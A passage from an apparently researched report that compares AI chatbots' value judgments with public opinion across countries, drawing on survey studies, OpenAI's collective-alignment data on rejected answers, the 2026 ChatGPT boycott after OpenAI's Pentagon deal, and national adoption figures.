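Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question in 30 ways, keeping its content the same but varying the instructions, which could be neutral, friendly or combative. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

They also calculated a *noise-to-signal ratio* for each model and question:

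(variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

A ratio above 1 means that a model's own inconsistency is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and the highest was 5.56. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. Homosexuality was one of the steadier topics, with a median ratio of 0.57, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings on it still had a standard deviation of 1.23 points across wordings, on a scale from 1 to 10.

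The ratio is a good reason to distrust rankings of individual models, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models lean the same way. Its denominator measures how much the models differ from each other, not from people. If all twelve models gave almost the same rating, the denominator would shrink and the ratio would rise, even if they were all far from public opinion in Nigeria.

### Does the language of the question matter?

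A Jordanian user will probably write in Arabic, and the language might lead a model to express Arab values. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages. They measured how far each model's answer was from the full spread of human answers, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible distance).

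| Model | Average distance, asked in English | Average distance, asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.337 | 0.341 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.309 | 0.319 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.359 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.311 | 0.345 |

Switching language changed the models' answers, but often in the wrong direction. Three of the four models matched local people's answers less closely, and Gemini improved only slightly. Telling a model the user's country, or asking it to predict how people there would answer, usually worked better, which matters for local versions of an assistant.

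Researchers at the IMT School in Lucca, Italy, and the University of Florence examined moral questions in many more languages. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, 13 of the survey's "justifiable" questions in the languages interviewers had used in each country. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the ratings. The model's ratings varied considerably between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

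The pattern differed by subject. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's ratings stayed within the range typical of Western countries whatever the language. The article is inconsistent about whether this made the model too strict or too permissive. Its results section describes the model as stricter than non-Western publics on these issues, but its discussion says the ratings converged on Western levels, which are more accepting. The second description fits the rest of the analysis better, so the model was probably more permissive than most non-Western publics.

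The model was stricter than people almost everywhere on bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims. The surveys found little acceptance of political violence in any country, yet the model's ratings were near the middle of the scale in many languages. Vicario and colleagues suggest that these ratings depended on what kind of violence the model took the question to mean. Looking only at divisive issues would miss this problem, even though an answer that seems to excuse political violence could offend people in every country at once.

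### From questionnaires to advice

People are more likely to describe an unhappy marriage to a chatbot and ask what to do than to ask it to rate divorce from 1 to 10. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten such dilemmas, on subjects including arranged marriage, elderly parents and a doctor's orders. He put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries, with and without a sentence naming the country. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (favours the group) to 5 (favours the individual).

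The audit reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was largest in Nigeria (1.85), while in Japan the advice was less individualist than local values (−0.43). Neither the average nor the national gaps are reliable, because the audit appears to use the wrong survey questions to measure local values. It uses question 71 for attitudes to authority, but in the survey's seventh wave that question asks about confidence in the government, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in an international catalogue of survey data. It uses question 75 for attitudes to gender, but that question asks about confidence in universities, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), so the audit in effect compared advice on whether a wife should keep her job with how much people trust universities.

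The scores for the advice itself don't depend on that mistake. Advice to Americans who asked in English without naming a country averaged 4.23. For the other nine countries, the average was 3.94 when users wrote in the local language without naming their country, and 3.74 when they named it. Advice in Hindi was the most balanced, at 3.15 without the country and 2.93 with it. The models usually favoured the individual but adjusted their advice to the user. The two scoring models' results correlated only moderately (0.575), and both models may share the biases of the models they scored.

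The dilemmas also invited individualist answers. The woman whose husband wants her to give up her job writes that she does not want to. Advice to keep working may contradict the majority view in her country, but it reflects her own wishes, and she decides whether to keep using the assistant. Her husband's family might judge the advice very differently.

### When a chatbot only describes

Users also ask for plain information about disputed subjects. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. The study covered two topics in each of 15 countries, such as caste in India and secularism in France. Experts asked for short descriptions in English and local languages, then scored them from 1 to 5 for neutrality,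 factual accuracy, balance and tone.

The chatbots were mostly neutral. National averages for neutrality ranged from 3.75 in Argentina and Indonesia to 4.69 in the United Kingdom. The chatbots scored lower on balance, meaning fair coverage of the relevant sides, averaging 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in France and India. Grok had the highest overall average (4.59) and Meta AI the lowest (3.63).

Dragomir and colleagues did not compare these expert judgments of quality with public opinion. Still, the judgments show that a model can describe a dispute in a country without taking a side, even when its questionnaire answers are far from that country's average. But people can object to a neutral description too. Several chatbots described in detail how Egyptian police raid and entrap gay people, and the experts scored the answers on this topic highly for accuracy and tone. An Egyptian official could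 object to such an account even if it contained no opinion about homosexuality. On West Papua, where some people want independence from Indonesia, chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" and left out much of the detail about alleged abuses by the security forces. That wording might suit the Indonesian government and anger Papuans.

### Distance and rejection

Part of the distance between a model and a country comes from disagreement inside the country. Suppose 62% of a population answer yes to a question and 38% answer no. On Wedgwood and colleagues' measure, a model that answers yes is still 0.38 away from the population, because one answer can't match both groups. An average distance of about 0.3 therefore doesn't prove that a model's values are foreign to a country.

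Disagreement within a country can exceed disagreement between countries. In Pew's 2019 figures on acceptance of homosexuality, the United States and Sweden were 22 points apart. If everyone who did not say "accept" counts as disagreeing with those who did, two randomly chosen Americans would differ 40% of the time, compared with 31% for an American and a Swede. A model that matched the American average would still contradict more than a quarter of Americans.

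An assistant could also be far from a country's average opinion and keep nearly all its users there. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of bribery and tax cheating were far from public opinion in most countries, but probably few people would abandon an assistant for being too strict about bribes. An assistant that matched the average exactly could still lose a minority who hold the opposite view sacred. A respondent who calls homosexuality "never justifiable" hasn't said whether she holds that view as a protected value, or whether she would mind an assistant that disagreed with her. Studies in which people rate the models' actual answers are better evidence of what they would reject.

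## Which model answers do people in different countries reject outright?

Most studies of AI answers ask people only which answer they like best, so they can't distinguish an answer that people like less from one they won't accept at all. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), by contrast, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt and could also mark any of them as unacceptable. OpenAI wanted to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

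OpenAI recruited the participants online. They had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. The sample was very uneven. It included 362 people living in the United States, 142 in Mexico, 136 in South Africa and 117 in the Netherlands, but only 38 in India and 10 in Japan. Nine of the countries, including Malaysia and South Korea, had at most 19 participants combined. The study can therefore show what kinds of answers people reject, but it can't support a comparison between, say, Japan and Kenya.

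*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with the published dataset, describes how OpenAI made the prompts. The researchers started from principles in the Model Spec on which people might reasonably disagree, such as presenting views from across the political spectrum. They then had a model imagine different opinions about the ideal reply and write answers to match. A question about immigration, for example, came with a libertarian answer and a Marxist one. This variety makes it easier to see what people reject. It also means that the rejection rates don't measure how often users meet unacceptable answers in ordinary use, because assistants seldom answer from a Marxist perspective.

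For each prompt, participants first marked any unacceptable answers and gave a reason. They then ranked all four answers twice, first by their own preference and then by what they thought would be best for the world. OpenAI intended the "unacceptable" mark for safety violations and very poor quality, so a mark doesn't always indicate a clash of values. Only about a quarter of the assessments in the published data (4,901 of 18,384) include a verdict on unacceptability.

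### A question about beef

One prompt asked whether people around the world should stop eating beef. Fourteen participants judged the answers.

| What the answer said | People who rejected it |
|---|---|
| There are environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations, and the decision is personal | 1 |
| Eating beef is a personal right, and nobody should impose a diet on others | 1 |
| People should not give up beef, because it is part of their heritage | 4 |
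| People should definitely stop, because cows are sentient and eating them is immoral | 9 |

Five participants rejected none of the answers. Only one participant rejected the even-handed answer or the one about personal rights. That participant rejected all four answers and gave the reason "we all deserve good things".

Seven of the nine people who rejected the answer against beef complained that it imposed an opinion or took the decision away from them. One wrote that a model "should not say something that someone must do". Another wrote in Spanish that the answer did not respect other people's individuality. None of the nine disputed that cows are sentient or argued that eating them is morally fine.

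These people mostly objected to being lectured, or told what to think or do. People can also object to the view itself, however politely the model expresses it. A developer might satisfy the first kind of objector by changing the model's tone, but would have to change its stance to satisfy the second.

The answer about personal rights offers some support for this reading. It took a side, putting personal freedom above any concern for animals or the environment, but it didn't tell anyone what to eat, and the only participant who rejected it rejected every answer. The other participants may simply have agreed with it, though. The beef prompt can't settle the matter, because the only answer that opposed eating beef was also the bossiest. A better test would show people two answers that both say eating beef is wrong, one that leaves the choice to the reader and one that tells the reader to stop.

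### When a change of tone would not help

The same 14 people also judged four answers to a user who wanted to design an engineering chat that would discourage women from joining. All four answers helped him. Five participants rejected all of them, mostly because they thought it was sexist to help exclude women, so a gentler tone would probably not have satisfied them.

Eleven participants rejected an answer that also claimed that separate forums reflect natural differences between men and women. Most objected to its sexism. But one rejected it because it began with an opinion nobody had asked for, although the instructions told the model not to share its opinions. A developer who counted only the rejections would miss that this person wanted a different change from the rest.

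Participants also rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, they favoured a respectful tone that neither praised nor condemned the practice. They gave positive ratings both to leaving out moral commentary and to pointing out the drawbacks for women. In answers to a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued for it, they favoured a clear moral objection, but also a neutral tone that didn't scold him.

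All of these wishes are hard to satisfy at once. A model could perhaps state its objection to the manager in one sentence and then explain the law, but some people would find even one sentence preachy, and others would find it too weak. Only the person who added a criterion rated it, so the ratings also don't always represent a group.

To test how well these criteria predicted people's choices, Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study in which 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, getting about three-quarters of the comparisons right. People's stated reasons are therefore a modest guide to what an individual prefers. This makes them less useful for finding vetoes,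 because the crowd's average can hide a veto held by a few people.

### Rejected, and ranked first

Participants didn't always treat a mark of "unacceptable" as a veto. On a prompt asking whether illegal immigrants take citizens' jobs, one participant rejected the libertarian answer for pushing a particular view, but still ranked it first, both personally and for the world, above a balanced answer they had not rejected.

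This participant may have felt that an AI should not take sides but still found the answer's argument the most convincing, or they may have been careless. Either way, the mark was at most an objection that other merits could outweigh. Shoppers similarly chose products with features they had called unacceptable. On the beef prompt, another participant rejected the answer telling people to stop but ranked it second-best for the world.

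Conversely, a participant who wrote that the answer against beef "leans towards fascism" marked nothing as unacceptable. People evidently use different thresholds, so the marks probably include some mild objections and leave out some strong ones.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies voting rules for deciding what a society should permit. The rules assume that people prefer every answer they accept to every answer they reject, but rejections and rankings in CoVal could conflict, so the researchers had to adjust their calculations. A developer who used the rejections to choose defaults would have to decide whether to follow a person's rejection or their ranking when the two disagree.

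### How often is there an answer that nobody rejects?

Dong and colleagues analysed 319 CoVal prompts. On 175 of them (55%), at least one of the four answers had no rejections. They had already excluded prompts on which nobody rejected any answer, so the share would otherwise be higher. On at least 52 prompts, most participants rejected one of the answers. A developer can therefore often avoid rejection by choosing a different answer to the same question.

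But on average, only about 17 people assessed each CoVal prompt. If 5% of the public would reject an answer, the chance that all 17 people in a random group would accept it is 0.95^17, or about 42%. Even an answer that 16% of the public would reject has about a 5% chance of getting no rejections. The absence of rejections in a group this small therefore doesn't show that nobody in a country of 100 million people would reject the answer.

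A single unusual participant can also distort the figure in the other direction. One person rejected all eight answers about beef and immigration. Without that person, each prompt would have had at least one answer that nobody rejected. On immigration, the person objected to the word "illegal", which the user had introduced.

The same 14 people judged several prompts, so their marks also show whether the objections come from the same people, which is crucial, as noted in the first section. The table adds a fourth prompt, in which a user wanted dialogue for a game where the villain uses an ethnic slur.

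| What the user asked for | Rejected at least one answer | Rejected the most unpopular answer | Rejected all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people should stop eating beef | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Whether illegal immigrants take jobs | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Dialogue containing a slur | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| A chat that discourages women | 12 | 11 | 5 |

On each prompt, the only people who rejected the least unpopular answer were those who rejected all four. If a developer had always used the least unpopular answer, six of the 14 participants would have received at least one answer they rejected, compared with 13 if it had always used the most unpopular one. Those six would have received an answer they rejected whichever answers the developer chose.

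The least unpopular answers drew 11 rejections in total, all from those six people. If the rejections had been independent, they would have come from eight or nine people on average. So the objections overlapped somewhat, which is good news for a developer who has to take many stances. But fourteen people and four prompts are far too few to establish a general pattern, and participants never saw some obvious alternatives. None of the answers on the chat for engineers refused to help, and none of the answers on immigration said that immigrants do take citizens' jobs. An answer saying that they do might have drawn many more rejections than the three in the table.

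The slur divided people most evenly. Four participants rejected every version of the dialogue and six rejected none. Of the remaining four, two accepted only the version that explained why the villain talks that way. An explanation can evidently make offensive material acceptable to some people, but it made no difference to those who thought a chatbot should never write the word.

### What OpenAI changed

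To compare its rules with public opinion, OpenAI gave the Model Spec to its model GPT-5 Thinking and had it rank the same answers. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is based on rankings, so it doesn't measure whether people would accept the answers. Two people can rank four answers in the same order even if one would accept all of them and the other none. OpenAI also warns that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the rules.

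OpenAI announced its response in August 2025. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, lists one change that OpenAI adopted, one it declined and one it deferred:

| Subject | What participants favoured | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted: the Spec would allow it whatever the politician, party or campaign, unless it exploits the traits of a person or group to manipulate them |
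| Political content tailored to particular people | More of it | Declined, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Allowing it | Deferred until further research and product work |

LLMBase, a website that also covered the announcement, gives the same account of the two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that an updated Spec followed on 12 September 2025, with several clarifications based on public input.

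Many participants wanted the model to do more on both subjects where OpenAI held back. OpenAI had reasons to be cautious, since participants judged single answers and weren't asked to consider mass political persuasion or children's safety. Still, OpenAI did not set these defaults by popularity alone.

OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, and compared their rankings and written reasons with its Model Spec. It did not describe any rule by which a certain number of "unacceptable" marks would block an answer. It acknowledged that disagreements among participants reveal cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone", and left those disagreements for future research.

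### Favourite answers in five countries

OpenAI's sample was too small and uneven to describe national opinion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey by Meta and the polling company YouGov. It covered 15,000 people, in samples chosen to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose their favourite answers but could not reject any.

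The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and each participant saw 20 of them. Every prompt came with four answers. One was the standard reply from Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, two expressed opposite values, and the last balanced those values. Most of the prompts used the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map described in the previous section: traditional versus secular values, and survival versus self-expression. In one example from the study, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time.

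Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 0 for the traditional or survival answer, 1 for the secular or self-expression answer, and 0.5 for the balanced one, then averaged each person's scores on each scale. In all five countries the averages centred on the balanced midpoint, but a substantial share of people favoured each of the four combinations of values. A person can average near the midpoint by choosing balanced answers, or by choosing a religious answer to one question and a secular answer to the next. In either case, a developer could not tell from a user's country which answer she prefers.

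The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 models and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the replies. In English, almost all the replies' average scores were on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range. The other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than every model on at least one scale. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

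Asking a model the same question several times did little to vary the values in its answers. When researchers drew four replies from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. When they asked it to write four replies representing diverse values, those shares rose to 60% and 53%. The models could therefore write traditional answers but rarely did so by default.

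Studies that let people choose only among a model's ordinary replies will often miss a preference for traditional ones. To avoid this, the researchers used the request for diverse values to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study how opinions differ on the same answers.

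The 59% don't necessarily reject what the models write. A grieving believer who would have liked a reply about faith might find a secular one comforting or cold, and her choice of favourite doesn't show which. It would help to add OpenAI's question about unacceptable answers to a representative survey like Meta's, particularly if the survey also asked whether people would stop using the assistant.

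### Who was missing, and what rejection cost

Neither study covered many of the places where a veto seems most likely. None of OpenAI's participants lived in China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan or Saudi Arabia, and Malaysia was the only Muslim-majority country in the sample. Some participants were originally from countries such as Iran and Egypt, but emigrants may differ from people who stayed. Participants also had to read English, which probably excluded many rural, older and less educated people. Meta's survey avoided that problem by translating its questions, but it included no Muslim-majority countries and no countries with closed political systems.

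Participants in OpenAI's study also lost nothing by rejecting an answer. They received their pay whether they marked all four answers or none, and they didn't have to give up a tool they relied on, so some people will mark an answer just to express annoyance. Others may accept an answer in an imaginary conversation that would upset them if they or their children received it in a real one.

The marks apply to single answers, not to the whole assistant. Someone who rejected the answer telling people to stop eating beef could still use the same assistant for other questions.

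## Do users leave an AI system over one value?

On Friday 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon for classified work. Its rival Anthropic had just lost that role for refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The user reaction is the clearest case so far of people abandoning an AI assistant over a contested value. Unlike survey participants, the people who left had to give something up.

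According to Sensor Tower (2026), which estimates app use, US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% on the Saturday. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose 775%. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports that US downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, when Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the country.

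By Monday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was conceding that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*). The same day the company announced new contract language that, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), rules out domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons", including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked the change to the backlash and noted on 3 March that nobody had formally signed it yet.

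The protest won a concession within three days, but the new language protected only Americans and did nothing for a German or Brazilian worried about surveillance. The protesters also objected to one of OpenAI's customers, not to anything ChatGPT had told them, so the case is only indirect evidence of whether people would leave over a model's defaults.

### What a 295% rise means

A day-over-day percentage can't show how many people left, because it gives only the change relative to the day before. If 1,000 people deleted the app on Friday, a 295% rise means that 3,950 deleted it on Saturday. If 100,000 deleted it on Friday, the same rise means that 395,000 deleted it on Saturday.

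Sensor Tower contrasts the 295% with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. That average probably reflects daily ups and downs, since steady growth of 9% a day would multiply uninstalls thirteenfold in a month. For example, if uninstalls rise from 100 to 150 (+50%) and then fall back to 100 (−33%), the two changes average about +8%, even though uninstalls end where they started.

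Sensor Tower also reports that average daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March were 200% higher than in the previous 30 days, or three times the usual number. Over four days, that adds about eight ordinary days' worth of uninstalls. Users did react, but uninstalls would have to continue at that rate for far longer to empty an app with hundreds of millions of users. Deleting the app also doesn't close an account, and some of these people may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser or reinstalled the app later.

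ChatGPT's downloads fell by less than its uninstalls rose. Gülen (2026), in *ChatGPT uninstalls skyrocket 295% after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*, reports that US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% on Saturday and a further 5% on Sunday. They had risen 14% on Friday, before the deal became public, so Sunday's downloads were only about 6% below Thursday's. Claude's downloads roughly doubled between Thursday and Saturday. Part of that gain also came before the deal became public, so some people were probably rewarding Anthropic for its refusal rather than leaving ChatGPT, which they could do without deleting any app.

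All these numbers are estimates. Appfigures, another tracking company, estimated Claude's rise on the Saturday at 88%, not 51%. Similarweb, a third tracker, cautioned that wider interest in AI tools might also have contributed.

### Who counted as a boycotter

A campaign called QuitGPT had been urging people to cancel ChatGPT for weeks before the Pentagon deal. It began over several grievances, which Futurism lists: a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a fund supporting Donald Trump, the US immigration enforcement agency's use of a ChatGPT-powered recruitment tool, and harm to users' mental health. Before the deal, the organisers claimed just over 17,000 pledges, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

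A week after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, the boycott campaign claimed 2.5 million people. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that the campaign counted anyone who had cancelled a subscription, promised to give up ChatGPT, or posted online about joining the boycott. By June the claimed total had reached four million. According to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, the campaign based that figure on website signatures, social media share counts and "credible app usage data". The total could therefore include people who shared a post about the boycott but kept using ChatGPT.

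Even if all 2.5 million had quit, they would have made up about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The blogger Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, considers a harsher scenario in which 10 million people leave, 5% of whom had been paying. OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, or 0.5% of the roughly $2 billion a month it was then earning. The 5% is probably too low, because the campaign targeted subscribers. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* put cancelled subscriptions at 1.5 million, though this figure is doubtful because the campaign counted loosely. That would have been about 3% of OpenAI's 50 million subscribers, a noticeable but survivable loss.

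The campaign looks more like a conditional refusal than a veto. In early February, QuitGPT promised to stop promoting the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to end all donations to Trump, the Republicans and the technology industry's political fund. The contract changes in March did not address that demand. Individual boycotters may have had other conditions, or none. Alfred Stephen, a software developer who cancelled his $20 subscription, called Brockman's donation the straw that broke the camel's back. If he meant that literally, he was making a trade-off, in which his objections added up until they outweighed the product's benefits.

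OpenAI made concessions on the contract even though the boycott did it little harm. It may have feared that more users would leave, or cared about its staff and reputation. Whatever the reason, a protest can change a company's conduct without noticeably reducing its number of users.

### More users, smaller share

ChatGPT kept growing. TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) collects OpenAI's statements about weekly users. Two OpenAI announcements, one on its spring funding round (OpenAI, 2026) and the other titled *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026), cover the months after the boycott.

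| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT | How OpenAI gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | Altman, at a developers' conference |
| 27 February 2026 | 900 million | Company announcement |
| 31 March 2026 | More than 900 million | Its own website |
| 31 August 2026 | More than 1 billion | Its own website |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Altman, at a developers' conference |
| Early December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion | Press briefing |

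The December figure comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report citing Bloomberg. The report adds that more than 100 million of these users were paying. In February OpenAI had counted 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. If the December total includes both groups, the number of paying users grew by about 70%. In early November another Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), quoted an OpenAI executive as saying that ChatGPT had added 200 million weekly users in two months.

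ChatGPT gained 100 million weekly users in the five months or so before the boycott, and it took about as long to gain the next 100 million. The second figure relies on OpenAI's announcement on 31 July, reported by CTV News, that it had passed a billion active users, which did not specify weekly users. These figures rule out a collapse, but they are too round to show a loss of four million people.

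OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The Pentagon deal can't explain why OpenAI missed that target, because the deal came two months after the deadline. Increased competition is a more likely cause.

Competition also accounts for much of ChatGPT's falling market share. The American Bazaar (2026), summarising a Sensor Tower report, says the share was 50% until January and 46% by the end of May, its first time below half. Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. These shares are proportional to monthly user counts (1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude), so Sensor Tower appears to count a person once for every assistant she uses. ChatGPT's share would then fall whenever one of its users also tries Gemini, even if she keeps using ChatGPT as much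 as before.

The decline also started long before the boycott. On a different measure, which covers only US mobile apps, Alberto reports that ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. Gemini gained about 10 points over that year and Grok nearly 14. Grok has attracted a lot of controversy, so its rise counts against the idea that users are fleeing controversy.

Sensor Tower's report mentions the Pentagon contract as one of the events that prompt people to switch. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare ChatGPT's use in the United States with its use in countries where few people had heard of the deal, and check how many of the users who left came back. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and names the countries that climbed fastest in messages per person, including the Dominican Republic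 and Austria, but it does not show how use in the United States changed after February.

In a June survey, Zou found that 34% of American AI users had used Claude in the past month, but only 7% used it for most of their tasks. For ChatGPT, the figures were 86% and 58%. Among people who ranked both on trust, 59% placed Claude higher. Many Americans had evidently tried Claude, and many trusted it more, without making it their main assistant. Zou has no comparable survey from before the boycott, so we can't tell from her figures how many people started using Claude because of it.

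People usually choose an assistant for practical reasons. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that ChatGPT's users rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important than better answers, and that Claude was strongest in technical tasks and Gemini in content creation. After a year of use, an assistant also holds a person's saved files, preferences and past conversations, which she has to move or abandon if she joins a boycott.

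### Countries that use AI most

AI adoption is high in some countries whose values differ sharply from the models', which suggests that a clash of values doesn't keep whole populations away from AI assistants. The United Arab Emirates, a Muslim monarchy that punishes blasphemy and insults to its rulers, uses AI more than any other country. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1% of its working-age residents used a generative AI product in early 2026, compared with 63.4% in Singapore, 48.6% in Norway, 31.3% in the United States and 17.8% worldwide. Qatar, at 41.8%, was also well ahead of the United States.

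Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own software, then adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The estimates cover use of any generative AI product, so they don't show whether people in the Emirates use ChatGPT or a local model. Most residents are foreigners, whose values may differ from those of citizens.

Government policy and access explain much of the ranking. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) points out that the Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and had used AI in public services for years before ChatGPT appeared. Poorer countries face more basic obstacles. About 66% of people in the Global South use the internet, compared with 90% in the Global North, and AI use was 15.4% in the South and 27.5% in the North.

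Usefulness in the local language matters too. The best free version of ChatGPT once scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam. GPT-4o later scored 75, and GPT-5 scored 100. As the models improved, the share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026. Microsoft credits the better models, along with government policy and a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. None of these causes required the models' values to become more Korean, though Microsoft didn't measure whether they had.

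These figures don't rule out the possibility that some people reject AI over a single value. Saudi Arabia's rate was only 26.2% in late 2025, and some non-users there may be refusing on principle. But if a clash of values deters people at all, its effect is plainly weaker than those of income, policy and language.

### Who uses DeepSeek, and why

DeepSeek's chatbot follows Chinese censorship on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it still had a large share of the market in some countries in 2025. Microsoft estimated that share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. The chatbot's use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, but it remained low in North America and Europe.

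Price is part of the explanation, because the chatbot is free and needs no credit card, which matters most where people are poor or have no card. But it is also free in South Korea and Israel, where hardly anyone uses it, so price alone can't explain a range from almost nothing to 56%.

The absence of American services fits the highest figures better. In Belarus, Cuba and Russia, US companies face restrictions or people have limited access to foreign technology. In South Korea and Israel, by contrast, people already had assistants that met their needs. Distribution helps explain DeepSeek's use in Africa, where Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it through partnerships and built it into telecom services. Microsoft doesn't estimate how many people started using DeepSeek that way, and it has a stake in the matter because it sells competing AI products.

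Censorship may deter some users in Europe and North America, but so may worries about data or a preference for ChatGPT. A Russian who uses DeepSeek doesn't necessarily approve of its censorship of Tiananmen. She may never have asked about it, and she has fewer alternatives. When people have no good substitute, their use of a system is the weakest evidence that they approve of it, although refusing to use it would be the best evidence of a veto.

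ChatGPT's growth in Africa supports the practical explanations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that since July 2023 ChatGPT's user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries, where OpenAI offers free and low-cost plans. An American and a Chinese assistant with very different political defaults have spread in Africa at the same time, both at little or no cost to users.

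### What people would give up for a principle

Experiments can separate values from access by offering everyone the same options. In Zou's experiment with assistant plans, described earlier, users most wanted to avoid human review of conversations. Even among those most concerned about their data, a discount of a little over $15 a month would have offset it. When respondents named the main reason for each choice, they gave price 38% of the time and human review 29%.

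Her survey also suggests that people often don't act on strong objections because they don't know what their assistant does. More than 80% of respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. Yet about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on them, and only 18% had ever paid for better privacy. Those who knew the policy took more steps to protect themselves, and knowledge predicted such steps better than concern did.

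*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covered more countries and values. The researchers asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to imagine a medical diagnosis, a loan application or a university course that involved AI. Each person then made 11 choices, each between two systems. The researchers described each system by four ethical principles, drawn at random from a list of 11 that included privacy, fairness, dignity and sustainability.

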